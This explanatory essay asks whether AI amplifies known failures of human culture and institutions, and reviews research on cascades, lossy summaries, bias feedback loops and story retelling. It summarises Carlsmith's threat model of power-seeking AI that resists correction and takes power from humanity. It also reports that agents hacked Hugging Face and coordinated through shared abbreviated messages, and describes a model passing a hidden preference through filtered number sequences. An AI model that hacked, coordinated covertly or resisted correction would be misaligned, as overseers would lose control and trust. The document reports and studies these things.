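# Does AI amplify the known risks of human culture and institutions?

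## How people think collectively and how it goes wrong

Collective cognition is how large numbers of people gather, store and use information through culture or institutions. Languages, recipes, markets, courts and scientific journals are all part of it, because each lets people act on knowledge they did not gather themselves. Anthropologists, economists and sociologists have long studied these arrangements and know a good deal about how they fail. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in many of them. They recommend songs, sort benefit claims and help scientists write papers. Whether AI makes the known failures worse depends on how collective cognition works and how badly it already failed without AI.

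### Why people depend on culture and institutions

People learn most of their skills from other people. Cultural transmission is the passing of beliefs, skills and stories from person to person by learning rather than by genes. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that human ingenuity owes more to this process than to individual brainpower. They point out that several people arrived independently at calculus, the telephone and natural selection, as one would expect if the necessary ideas were already circulating. They also review an experiment in which successive "generations" of volunteers learned to tie climbing knots or copy an image in a photo-editing program. Some volunteers could learn from more members of the previous generation than others could. Both groups had naturally gifted members, but by the last generation the worst performer in the group with more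 people to learn from did better than the best performer in the other group.

A community can preserve a technique that none of its members fully understands. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers of north-central Tanzania, make powerful bows that kill a wide range of prey, and boys begin copying their elders' bow-making at about three years old. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports that Jacob Harris and Brian Wood asked 64 skilled bow-makers how small changes to a bow, such as a stronger draw or a wider gap between string and bow, would affect the arrow's speed or the noise. The bow-makers understood some of these trade-offs but not others. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and custom seemed to determine some design choices.

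Researchers dispute how blind such copying is. The more famous example is bitter manioc (cassava), a root that contains cyanide and that some Amazonian peoples make safe by a long routine of grating, washing, boiling and resting. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, people who follow the routine explain it by saying "this is our culture". But Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, asked the anthropologist who did the fieldwork and learned that the puzzling last step, letting the mash stand for some days, also makes the bread taste better. Experiments have produced conflicting results. *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reached the conclusion in its title, but a later experiment with the same set-up, cited in *Negative observational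 learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, found that understanding does help. The Hadza evidence supports the modest claim that partial understanding is enough to keep a good technique going, and the same is presumably true of bad techniques.

Institutions extend what culture does through lasting rules and roles that coordinate people. Markets, state agencies and scientific journals are examples. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) classes markets and bureaucracies as social technologies, meaning ways of organising information and relations among many people, and large AI models as the newest of them. Its standard example is the price, taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A baker who sees the price of flour rise uses less of it, without having to learn whether the cause was a drought or a port strike. Other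 institutions work more like filters. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes how schools, journals and courts keep some ideas in circulation and drop others. This makes a culture stable but also locks in some poor choices, such as the different railway gauges that neighbouring countries still use.

### Five ways it goes wrong

Practices can spread for reasons that have little to do with whether they are true or useful. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) models this for folk remedies. In the simplest version, sick people adopt a remedy after seeing another sick person use it, and each user stops displaying it on recovering, giving up or dying. The expected number of converts per user is c / (r + e + a + d), where c is the rate at which a user gains converts, r the natural recovery rate, e the extra recovery due to the remedy, a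 the rate at which users abandon it and d the death rate. A better remedy has a higher e, which shortens the display, but a lower a, because satisfied users persist. Which remedy spreads more depends on which effect is larger. Using the paper's values of twelve converts a year and a two-month illness, and leaving deaths aside, a useless remedy would gain two converts per user and one that halved the illness would gain one, if nobody abandoned either. Good remedies do better when people keep using them while healthy, or when the illness keeps coming back.

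That is a model, but de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, measured a related distortion by comparing Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with clinical trials of the diet. About six months in, 93% of reviewers who gave figures reported losing 10 kg or more, against 27% of the participants in one trial. The average loss was about 25 kg in the reviews and 7 kg in the trials. The likelier explanation is that people who did well were keener to write reviews, not that the reviews were fake. Fake reviews would probably have come in bursts, but the gap appeared in every period from 1996 to 2012. The distortion also affected choices, as volunteers preferred a diet with typical reviews to one whose reviews the researchers had selected and edited to match the trial results.

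In an information cascade, people also follow earlier choices and disregard their own information. *History and evolution of cytogenetics* describes something similar in the counting of human chromosomes. Humans have 46, but in 1912 de Winiwarter reported 47 in men and 48 in women. In the early 1920s Painter settled on 48 for both sexes, although by his own account he could find only 46 in his best cells. At least 40 later studies over 33 years agreed with him. Harper, who reviewed the episode fifty years after the count was corrected, says one cause was the influence of accepted conclusions on how researchers interpreted later results.

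Deference cannot be the whole explanation, though. In 1952 Tao-Chiuh Hsu, working with better techniques, found 48 chromosomes in 91 of 124 spleen cells and 46 in only 11, according to *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation*. Someone who had never heard of Painter would probably have reported 48 from those cells. In a correlated error like this, many decision-makers make the same mistake at once, so they cannot correct one another. Forty confirmations that all rest on the same inadequate way of preparing cells may be worth little more than one. A Hoover Institution commentary describes a similar error in finance, arguing that before the 2008 crisis bank executives and their regulators were all overconfident in their controls on risk. The executives' firms lost heavily, which suggests that the executives believed what they were telling others.

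The same crisis is the usual example of how summaries can fail. A lossy representation is a summary, such as a price or a benefit category, that discards detail which nobody can recover from it. Discarding detail is normally useful, since no one could manage an economy receipt by receipt, and it does harm only when the missing detail turns out to matter. According to Farrell and colleagues, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables, and the apparent stability hid the instability building up in housing. In *Rethinking Macroeconomic Policy*, an International Monetary Fund staff paper, Blanchard, Dell'Ariccia and Mauro (2010) describe the pre-crisis view of monetary policy as "one target, inflation, and one instrument, the policy rate". Core inflation was stable in most advanced economies until the crisis, but Blanchard and his colleagues think a better number would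 not have helped much, because "no single index will do the trick."

They admit that this is a caricature and that many central bankers watched house prices as well. The records of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, support them. In an article on the economics site VoxEU about their study of its meeting transcripts, Golub, Kaya and Reay reject a narrow focus on inflation as the explanation. In June 2005 some of the bank's staff told the interest-rate committee that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20 percent, and several members raised concerns about risky lending, but these concerns faded. Discussion centred on one staff forecast, which was based on a model with only a limited financial sector. In September 2007, with markets already in trouble, the research director remarked that much of what had happened there "doesn't even directly feed into our models". The bank had 2,500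 supervisory staff with access to the firms concerned, yet the supervision division was mentioned only eight times in the meetings of 1996 to 2007. The committee's leaders also held a belief unrelated to summaries, that dealing with the aftermath of a bubble was safer than trying to burst it.

*Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Economic Sociology and Political Economy, 2014) describes a similar reading of the transcripts by Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz. As late as December 2007, the committee had not connected housing, subprime mortgages and the securities built out of them. The three researchers blame the macroeconomic theory its members used to understand the economy. So the detail left out of the committee's model of the economy probably did more damage than the detail left out of the inflation figure, and much of what was missing was available inside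 the Federal Reserve.

Institutions can also come to pursue a measure in place of their purpose. A school that drills its pupils for the test has begun to aim at something other than education, whereas a forecaster with an incomplete model still wants the forecast to be right. The Federal Reserve is a small example. Its research staff gave increasing priority to publishing in academic journals over analysing policy. Golub, Kaya and Reay suggest in their VoxEU article that this probably made it harder for the committee to see the emerging risks, though they do not try to measure the effect. Journal articles are easy to count and are a fair sign of a capable economist, but the bank employed some 500 economists to understand the economy.

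### What has kept these failures in check

Societies have lived with these problems for a long time, partly because they have correction mechanisms, which detect and reverse collective errors. Some of these mechanisms protect independent judgement. In the Great Sanhedrin, the assembly of ancient Israel, the lowest-ranking members spoke first, and Henrich and Muthukrishna report the same custom in the Canadian Supreme Court. Junior judges cannot defer to senior colleagues whose views they have not yet heard. The secret ballot similarly helps voters decide independently.

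Variety preserves alternatives that a group may need later. A population in which everyone copies everyone else can settle on an early idea and improve it so fast that better ideas, still undeveloped, never catch up. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 and largely vanished for a century after Ford's Model T beat them on price and range. In laboratory experiments, groups split into partly connected subgroups can outperform groups in which everyone sees everything. But variety also has a drawback, and no amount of it is right for every group. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) describes the drawback with a simple model in which each person has a learning capacity b and there are M fields to learn. Specialists reach a skill of b in one field but share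 no knowledge with specialists in another. If everyone learns everything, they understand one another perfectly but reach only b/M in each field.

Appeal allows people affected by an error to contest it. This matters most where an institution works with categories, because the person it has misclassified often knows the detail that the category left out. People can raise objections through courts, editors and libel law. Debate also helps because people spot flaws in other people's arguments more easily than in their own. Competition is a cruder method. Organisations that produce more reliable knowledge can grow and be imitated while others shrink, but competition rewards what is better now, as the Model T shows.

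Another check on institutions is that they have needed people to run them, which is easy to overlook because hardly anyone designed it as a check. A ministry's order takes effect only if officials carry it out, and an official who finds it absurd can delay it, bend it or complain to a newspaper. It is hard to say how much protection this gives, since officials have also carried out many terrible orders.

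Correction can be slow even when the means exist. The human chromosome count stayed wrong until Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, used a technique that spread the chromosomes out clearly enough to count easily. They made 261 exact counts in tissue from four embryos and wrote that they were surprised to find 46. Larger safeguards such as peer review, deposit insurance and securities regulators took sustained effort by particular people, as Farrell and colleagues stress, and needed continual revision afterwards.

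### What it means for AI to amplify a failure

The human baseline is the size of a failure when only people, or older tools and institutions, are involved. Amplification means that the failure is larger, faster, more widespread or harder to correct with AI than it was at that baseline. Judging a case therefore requires knowing how large the failure was among people, how large it is with AI, what used to correct it, and whether that correction still works.

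Researchers often show only that an AI system causes a harm, which does not by itself show that AI amplifies it. Suppose a chatbot says that people lose 10 kg from six months on the Atkins diet, when trials show about 7. That error is worth fixing, but someone who would otherwise have read the Amazon reviews, which average 25 kg, now has a more accurate idea of the diet. The baseline has to be whatever people would have used instead of AI, which is seldom a careful expert with unlimited time. Farrell and colleagues treat it as an open question when the imperfections of large models are better or worse than those of systems built around human knowledge workers.

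A smaller error can still be amplified in another respect. If the chatbot replaced many separate sources, far more people would believe the same wrong figure, and the error might be harder to correct because fewer people would have a different figure to compare it with. The third and fourth questions therefore matter as much as the first two. Where nobody has measured the failure in people, we can conclude at most that AI has it too.

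Much of the debate about AI risk concerns radically superhuman systems, meaning ones far more capable than humanity's combined efforts across nearly all tasks. This is a much higher standard than outperforming any one person. If Henrich and Muthukrishna are right about where ability comes from, AI should be compared with humanity's whole accumulated stock of skills and institutions rather than with a single expert. AI systems in 2026 exceed people at some tasks but are not radically superhuman.

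For each risk, we therefore need to know whether it depends on AI becoming much more capable than it is now. Some risks plainly do, such as an AI system outwitting every institution at once. But the five failures above did not need anyone to be unusually clever. A useless remedy spreads because its users stay ill, and forty laboratories can agree on a wrong number because they prepare cells in the same way. An AI system that many people copy from or rely on could have similar effects at its present level of ability. To remove the reluctant official as a check, a system would only have to do the official's job acceptably and at a lower cost.

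## The claim that AI is the next social technology

In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues argued that large AI models are a social technology, so people should expect the sort of trouble from them that print, markets and bureaucracies caused. They also denied that the models are intelligent agents, but that claim has held up less well than the comparison with earlier technologies.

### From prices to language models

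The comparison rests on compression, which means reducing a large amount of information to a summary that loses some of the detail. A price summarizes facts about supply and demand, and an election summarizes opinion. Millions of people vote for different reasons and with different strengths of feeling. The count produces a government, but nobody can work out the reasons from the count. States sort people into categories such as "disabled" or "self-employed" so that officials can handle millions of cases under the same rules.

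A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that developers train on large bodies of text to produce and process language. In the basic form of training, the system repeatedly predicts the next word of a text and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors. The result is a statistical summary of how people write. Farrell and colleagues borrow the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of such models to JPEGs, image files that save space by discarding fine detail. A job applicant who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants, much as a baker who checks the price of flour draws on what farmers and shippers know.

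There is decent evidence that LLMs hold a usable summary of culture. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-3, trained on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic, successfully predicted what Republicans and Democrats would later argue about vaccine mandates. In other studies, researchers asked models to answer surveys as particular kinds of people, and the answers captured over 80% of the variance in what such people said. The models were worse at reproducing how much individuals differ from one another, as one would expect of a summary.

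Several predictions about harm follow. A model that is accurate on average will do best in situations that were common in its training text and worst in rare or new ones. Farrell and colleagues think this could lead to homogenisation, a loss of variety in what a population writes, thinks or does. The sociologist Max Weber feared that bureaucracy would have the same effect, while John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would acquaint people with other ways of life. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether AI will do what Weber feared or what Mill hoped. They more firmly expect power to shift towards those who can fully use the models and away from those who supply the data or have the models used on them. They also expect a familiar conflict between people who produce information and companies that distribute it, since each side gains when the other charges less.

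An analogy like this can help identify where to look for harm, but it is little help in judging how large any harm will be or whether the benefits outweigh it. Print spread falsehoods and also helped bring about the Enlightenment, so someone who knows only that AI resembles print can't yet tell whether to welcome it.

### Who gains from a simplification

The power shift is easier to see in an older case. In nineteenth-century Chicago, the grain trade adopted a few broad grades so buyers no longer had to inspect every load. The historian William Cronon describes how this favoured the owners of the grain elevators, who bought and stored the farmers' crops. Suppose the top grade allows up to 2% dirt. One farmer delivers wheat with 1% dirt and gets the top price, while another delivers the same amount with 2.5% and gets less. The elevator owner mixes the two loads to get 1.75% dirt and sells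 all of it as top grade. The farmers felt robbed, but the scheme looked technical and they had trouble explaining what was wrong with it.

So the detail that a summary drops may be worth money to whoever can still see it. The farmers could at least read the grading rules. Nobody can fully tell which distinctions an LLM has lost, because researchers understand only part of how these models represent their training text. People who lose out when a company or state agency relies on such a model may therefore find it even harder to explain how, which weakens appeals as a way to correct mistakes.

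### Corporations, collectives and machine culture

Farrell and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat markets and states as agents, and they blame the human fondness for stories with characters. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, argues in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that corporations are agents. He uses a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, and a corporation does both. It also has goals, makes plans, and stores knowledge in documents and in the skills of its staff. A large corporation is also distinct from any of its members. Apple, for example, fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985.

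Kuipers's definition is broad enough to include a thermostat, but the rest of his argument does not depend on it. Corporations have no fixed lifespan, and competition eliminates those that fail to protect their wealth, so the survivors act as if they wanted to survive. They spend money to influence the laws meant to restrain them. They also cannot feel shame or guilt, which societies usually rely on to discipline people who behave badly without breaking the law. Kuipers does not think corporations are beyond reform. American courts let a company consider its workers or the environment if it can justify this as being in its shareholders' long-term interests, and he hopes corporations could make better use of their employees' consciences.

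If Kuipers is right, something can be both a social technology and an agent. But the corporations he describes still depend on people for imagination and moral sense, which provides the same accidental protection as reluctant officials in a ministry. He briefly imagines a company with no human workers or even shareholders, which would lack that protection.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea of intelligent groups in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls a system a collective superintelligence if it consists of many smaller intellects and their combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general fields. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) write in *Unsocial Intelligence* that he treats firms, academic communities and "even humankind as a whole" as ways of increasing intelligence. A superintelligence could therefore come from organising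 many moderately able systems well, even if none of them is brilliant. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that humanity's combined intelligence is hard, perhaps impossible, to measure. The term "radically superhuman" has the same problem, so it might be hard to tell when an AI system was nearing that standard.

Anthropologists and biologists who study culture as an evolving system ask which part of the process a technology changes. Culture evolves through variation (new ideas and practices appear), transmission (people learn them) and selection (some catch on and others do not). In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues give examples from Europe between 1300 and 1600. Gunpowder from China added variation, the printing press changed transmission, and the revival of classical taste changed selection. They argue that AI is now changing all three at once. Recommender systems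 affect selection by influencing which songs and posts reach people, chatbots affect transmission by passing on knowledge, and some AI systems add variation by producing new things.

Their main example of something new is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game it played a move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. It had learned partly from records of human games and partly by playing against itself. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became stronger than any human player. Professional players had improved very little between 1950 and 2016, and then improved suddenly. They copied some of AlphaGo's moves but also began to find moves that neither they nor the program had played before. These programs are hard to describe as lossy summaries of human Go.

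### The objection that AI systems are agents

The main objection to the social technology argument is that AI systems, unlike market prices, can have aims and abilities of their own. Carlsmith (2021) explains why that would matter in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He defines agentic planning as using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A system that writes a business plan on request does not qualify unless it writes the plan to achieve some objective. Carlsmith is concerned with systems that plan in this sense, outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, hacking or persuasion), and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

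Carlsmith's argument has six steps, all of which would happen by 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use; (4) some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause about a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this grows until humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones, and arrived at about 5% for all six. In 2022 he raised this to more than 10%.

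A power-seeking AI agent would try to defeat the people correcting it, whereas an ordinary accident such as nuclear contamination can be hard to clean up but involves no deliberate resistance. The safeguards for print and markets, such as libel law and securities regulators, faced plenty of opposition, but it came from people such as publishers and bankers, not from the technologies themselves. If AI systems come to resist correction themselves, the history of those safeguards is a poor guide to how well new ones will work. Carlsmith does not think the history of corporations helps much either. He counts corporations as human agents because human abilities limit them and human values guide them in ways that would not apply to a company made up entirely of machines.

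All this concerns future systems and does not show that the social technology argument is wrong about present ones. Carlsmith also assumes that if a harmful AI system does not seek power, people will probably notice the harm and correct it before it becomes catastrophic. The history of collective error makes this doubtful. The wrong chromosome count lasted for more than thirty years. A larger harm would attract more attention than that comparatively trivial error, but the case shows that an error can last for decades without any agent resisting its correction.

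### What the agents and discoveries of 2026 change

In 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models "simply sample and generate text and images" and have no conception of truth and falsity. They argued that making the models bigger would not turn them into agents. They accepted that some artificial system might one day explore the world, revise its beliefs and set itself new goals as people do, but they thought all existing systems were "very far" from doing so.

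By 2026 one of the four, James Evans, was writing about AI agents. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes systems that copy themselves, give each copy part of a task and combine the results. In another paper, Guilbeault, Evans and colleagues still endorse the view that AI is a cultural and social technology, but they also call a model "a new actor" in the culture it summarises. They recount how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Separate agents discovered one another, set up a message board and exchanged abbreviated messages to do better on tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible. This looks like planning in Carlsmith's sense, though it does not settle whether the agents understood what power over people would bring them.

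A defender of the 2025 paper could reply that the language model inside these agents is still a summary of text. That may be true, but the claim would then apply only to the model, and people increasingly use the larger systems built around it.

The claim about innovation needs more care, because different machines innovate in different ways. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would keep a strategy that a machine had found. Volunteers made ten moves through a network of links worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the most valuable links, but people tend to avoid losses. The experiment had 30 populations, each with five successive generations of eight players, and later players could watch and copy earlier ones. In 15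 of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had found the strategy by trial and error in under five minutes.

In the populations without machines, one participant out of 600 discovered the strategy. In nine of the 15 populations that had started with machines, people learned it in every later generation, although the machines were present only in the first. In the other six, it died out. Between 30% and 50% of the players in each generation could describe the strategy in writing, so they were not merely imitating moves. So a machine can supply an innovation and people can preserve it. However, the researchers had designed the task around a known human weakness, and their machine was not a language model. Like AlphaGo, it learned from the results of its own moves and not from human text, so the experiment does not contradict what Farrell and colleagues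 said about large models.

Stronger evidence against them comes from mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's language model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A system that only recombined existing text in likely ways would be very unlikely to produce such a proof. Claude's success may be partly because developers no longer train models only to predict text. Evans and colleagues report that when developers reward a model solely for reaching correct answers, it begins to question and check its own reasoning, as though several people were arguing. Rewarding correct answers favors distinguishing true from false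 in a way that next-word prediction alone did not. This training works best where someone can check the answer, and its effect on a model that advises on a divorce or a housing policy is less clear.

The claim that AI systems cannot act or discover things has therefore failed. Part of it may still hold, because people chose the problem in each of these cases, and Farrell and colleagues regarded designing new goals as one mark of an intelligent agent. The account of compression also holds, since models still learn most of what they know about human life from a record that people made, and still handle common situations better than rare ones. The point about power holds too, because it depends on who controls the models, not on whether they are agents.

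Past technologies are now a weaker guide to future dangers, because some of those dangers have no precedent. Guilbeault and colleagues describe an experiment in which one AI model with a particular preference generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the preference, even though the researchers had filtered out every reference to it. An editor who checks text for slant could not have found the preference by reading the numbers.

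Evans and colleagues now want to build institutions for AI agents. A courtroom works because "judge" and "attorney" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and the researchers suggest similar roles for machines. For example, a labour ministry's AI might audit a company's hiring software. The researchers do not test the idea. Such an audit would give little protection if the auditor and the hiring software came from the same underlying model and shared its blind spots.

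### Whether AI could improve collective cognition

The social technology argument also allows for benefits. Farrell and colleagues suggest that models with different perspectives could debate one another, or find patterns across human knowledge no single person could see. Better collective cognition would be valuable well beyond the fields where AI is used. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, compare it to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps with both gusts of wind and stumbles. The outcome of a pandemic or a war depends partly on how well groups of people pool what they know.

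Pooling can work quickly. In one contest, teams had to find ten weather balloons placed around the United States. The winners did it within nine hours by rewarding people for recruiting likely searchers as well as for finding balloons. Yang and Sandberg also review experiments in which some small groups outperformed others on a wide range of tasks, from brainstorming to moral reasoning. How members interacted mattered more than how clever they were, and groups did worse when their members' judgements were highly correlated. Yang and Sandberg say only that groups that include AI are promising and underexplored.

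*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a few simple programs, acting at random, helped people in a network to coordinate. The randomness probably helped by disrupting arrangements that suited each neighbourhood of the network but not the whole. If so, a machine can help a group coordinate without being intelligent.

The best-known attempt to help people deliberate is the "Habermas machine", which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about the conditions for fair public debate. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a policy question. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks a winner by simulating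 a vote. The members then criticise the winning statement and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups often moved closer to agreement during a discussion.

This is better evidence than most because it compares the AI with human mediators. But the mediators were other participants, not professionals, and 56% is a modest majority. People can also agree and be wrong, as when forty laboratories agreed that humans have 48 chromosomes instead of 46. Successful statements did incorporate objections from the minority, which is a good sign. But if the same model drafted statements for thousands of groups, it would have more influence over their wording than any human mediator has had, and any slant in its drafts would appear in all of them.

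## Biased judgements and retold stories

A slant in an AI system's output does more damage if users absorb it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used experiments with 1,401 participants to test whether this happens. They also ran a version of their main task without AI to provide a human baseline.

### How a slight lean becomes a strong one

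Fifty people saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each array were more sad or more happy on average. Half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. They did so 57% of the time in the first quarter of the trials and 52% after that, so they seem to have corrected themselves with practice.

Glickman and Sharot then used the 5,000 answers to train a modest neural network, a program that learns from examples, to classify images. It classified 65% of a new set of arrays as more sad, although again only half were. When the researchers trained the same network on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so its design was not the cause.

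The bias grew because training rewards correct predictions, and the labels were inconsistent. Suppose the labels have nothing to do with the faces, and 53% of them are "sad". Guessing "sad" 53% of the time would be right in 50.2% of cases (0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47), while always guessing "sad" would be right in 53%. Training for accuracy should therefore produce a network that always chooses "sad", and it did when Glickman and Sharot tried labels like these. When they instead used correct labels with 3% of them switched, the bias stayed at 3%, because the faces now predicted almost every label and the network had little to gain from favouring the more common one.

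People's real answers were somewhere in between, and an invented example shows how 53% could become 65%. Suppose 35 of every 100 arrays look fairly sad, and people call them sad 70% of the time. Another 35 look fairly happy, and people call them sad 30% of the time. The remaining 30 are too close to tell, and people call them sad 60% of the time. People then choose "sad" for 24.5 + 10.5 + 18 = 53 arrays in 100. A network that learns the most common answer for each kind of array chooses "sad" for 35 + 0 + 30 = 65.

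In the experiment, the network was slightly more accurate than the people who supplied its training data (66% against 63%), but its bias was about five times as large. Anyone who compared only accuracy would have thought the network was an improvement and missed the larger bias.

### What people learned from the network

Another 50 people first did the task alone and called 49.9% of the arrays sad. For each of 300 further arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed. They also learned the network's bias towards "sad" and applied it in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's. The share of first answers that were "sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials with the network to 61% in the last.

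In the all-human version, 50 people took the network's place. They watched 100 arrays along with the first group's answers, then judged ten new arrays on their own. They chose "sad" 55% of the time, which was not reliably different from the original 53%. A final group then saw these people's answers, as the others had seen the network's. This group chose "sad" 51% of the time both before and during the exercise, and the rate did not rise over time. When they disagreed with the answer they were shown, they changed their minds only 11% of the time.

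On this task, the lean grew by about ten percentage points with AI and not at all without it. The AI and human versions differed in how far the source leaned and in how much people trusted it. Glickman and Sharot separated these two factors by giving some participants false labels. When people saw the network's answers but believed they came from another person, their "sad" rate rose from 51% to 55%. When they saw human answers but believed they came from an AI, it rose from 49% to 55%. Each factor alone produced roughly half the full effect. The label had a particularly large effect on how readily people changed their answers. They changed 32% of them when a disagreeing human was labelled as an AI, almost as many as with the real network.

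People have long given extra weight to respected sources. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) found that when people passed on a creation story told in a high-prestige or low-prestige regional accent, the accent's prestige was a significant factor, as was the story's content. Different groups of people, though, look up to different tellers.

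People can also amplify a slight tendency. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which each participant learned a small artificial language from the previous participant's output. The first version contained unpredictable variation, such as two interchangeable ways of marking the same thing. Each learner had only a weak preference for regularity, yet over successive learners the unpredictable variation disappeared completely. Glickman and Sharot's human chain had only one generation of learners, who judged ten arrays each, and a longer chain might have drifted too. Their result is good evidence that AI amplifies a slight tendency faster than people do, but weaker evidence that people would never amplify it.

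The main experiment also ran the feedback loop only once. Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which people train a biased system, the system biases more people, and so on. That is a reasonable extrapolation, but observing it would have required training a second network on the answers of people who had worked with the first.

### When the AI is accurate

The same kind of learning can also improve people's judgement. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They worked with three simple programs: one always gave the correct figure, one overstated it by about 25 points on average, and one made random errors of about the same size. With the accurate program, the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased program, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. Both effects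 were larger in follow-up experiments in which people worked with one program for longer, though the 25-point bias still shifted their estimates by only about five points.

More worryingly, participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, though the two had influenced them equally. People can't do much to correct for an influence they don't notice.

A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, only 44% of financial managers are men of any race. Fifty people looked at line-ups of six faces and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed sets of the generated images, each for a second and a half, and did more line-ups. They chose the White man 32%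 of the time before seeing the images and 38% afterward. A group who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

This is the most realistic of the three tasks, but it has the weakest baseline. Without Stable Diffusion, someone who needed a picture of a financial manager would probably have used a stock photo, and those may be skewed as well. The experiment shows that the images influence people, but showing amplification would have required a comparison group who saw stock photos.

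If poor accuracy makes a bias grow, better AI should reduce the problem, at least where there are correct answers to train on, as there are for face arrays and moving dots. Whether a job applicant is promising or a news story is important is much more a matter of opinion, so the training data for such judgements will always be closer to the inconsistent answers of those first 50 people.

### How stories change when people retell them

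Most of what people pass on is longer than a single judgement. Since the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's work in 1932, researchers have studied retelling with a method like the game of telephone. One person reads a text and reproduces it, the next person does the same with that version, and the researchers look at what is left. *From Storytelling to Facebook*, a recent example with 1,080 people in chains of three, used pairs of stories that differed in one detail. For instance, one version of a story about a hospital outbreak gave contact with contaminated faeces as the likely source. If such a detail survives better than its neutral counterpart, the difference must come from the detail, because the rest of the story is the same.

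Studies like this have found fairly consistent patterns in how people retell stories. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, reports that people are better at passing on negative information than positive, social information than other kinds, and details that fit a stereotype than details that contradict it. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) adds from earlier research that retold stories become simpler and more alike, that expressions of doubt fade, and that claims get separated from their sources. Emotional content spreads particularly well.

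So the human baseline is poor. A rumour that has passed through several people has probably lost its caveats and gained in drama.

### Chains of language models

In 2023 Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave a large language model material from the human experiments. The model showed many of the same preferences as people, including for negative, social and threatening content and for gender stereotypes. The *Trade-offs* review concludes that the model had picked these up from text that people wrote.

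Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains. They passed each of 20 texts through 50 copies of the same model, with instructions either to rephrase the text, to take inspiration from it or to continue it. They ran every chain five times with each of six models, for a total of 1,800 chains. At each step a program scored the text for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

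They were looking for attractors, the states towards which a chain moves wherever it starts. To find one, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s lies between −1 and 1, running the chain repeatedly brings the property to a fixed point at I / (1 − s). Perez and colleagues call 1 − s the strength of the attractor. For example, if I is 400 characters and s is 0.2, the fixed point is 400 / 0.8 = 500 characters and the strength is 0.8. One pass through the chain would turn a text of 1,000 characters into one of 600 and a text of 100 characters into one of 420, removing four fifths of the difference in their lengths.

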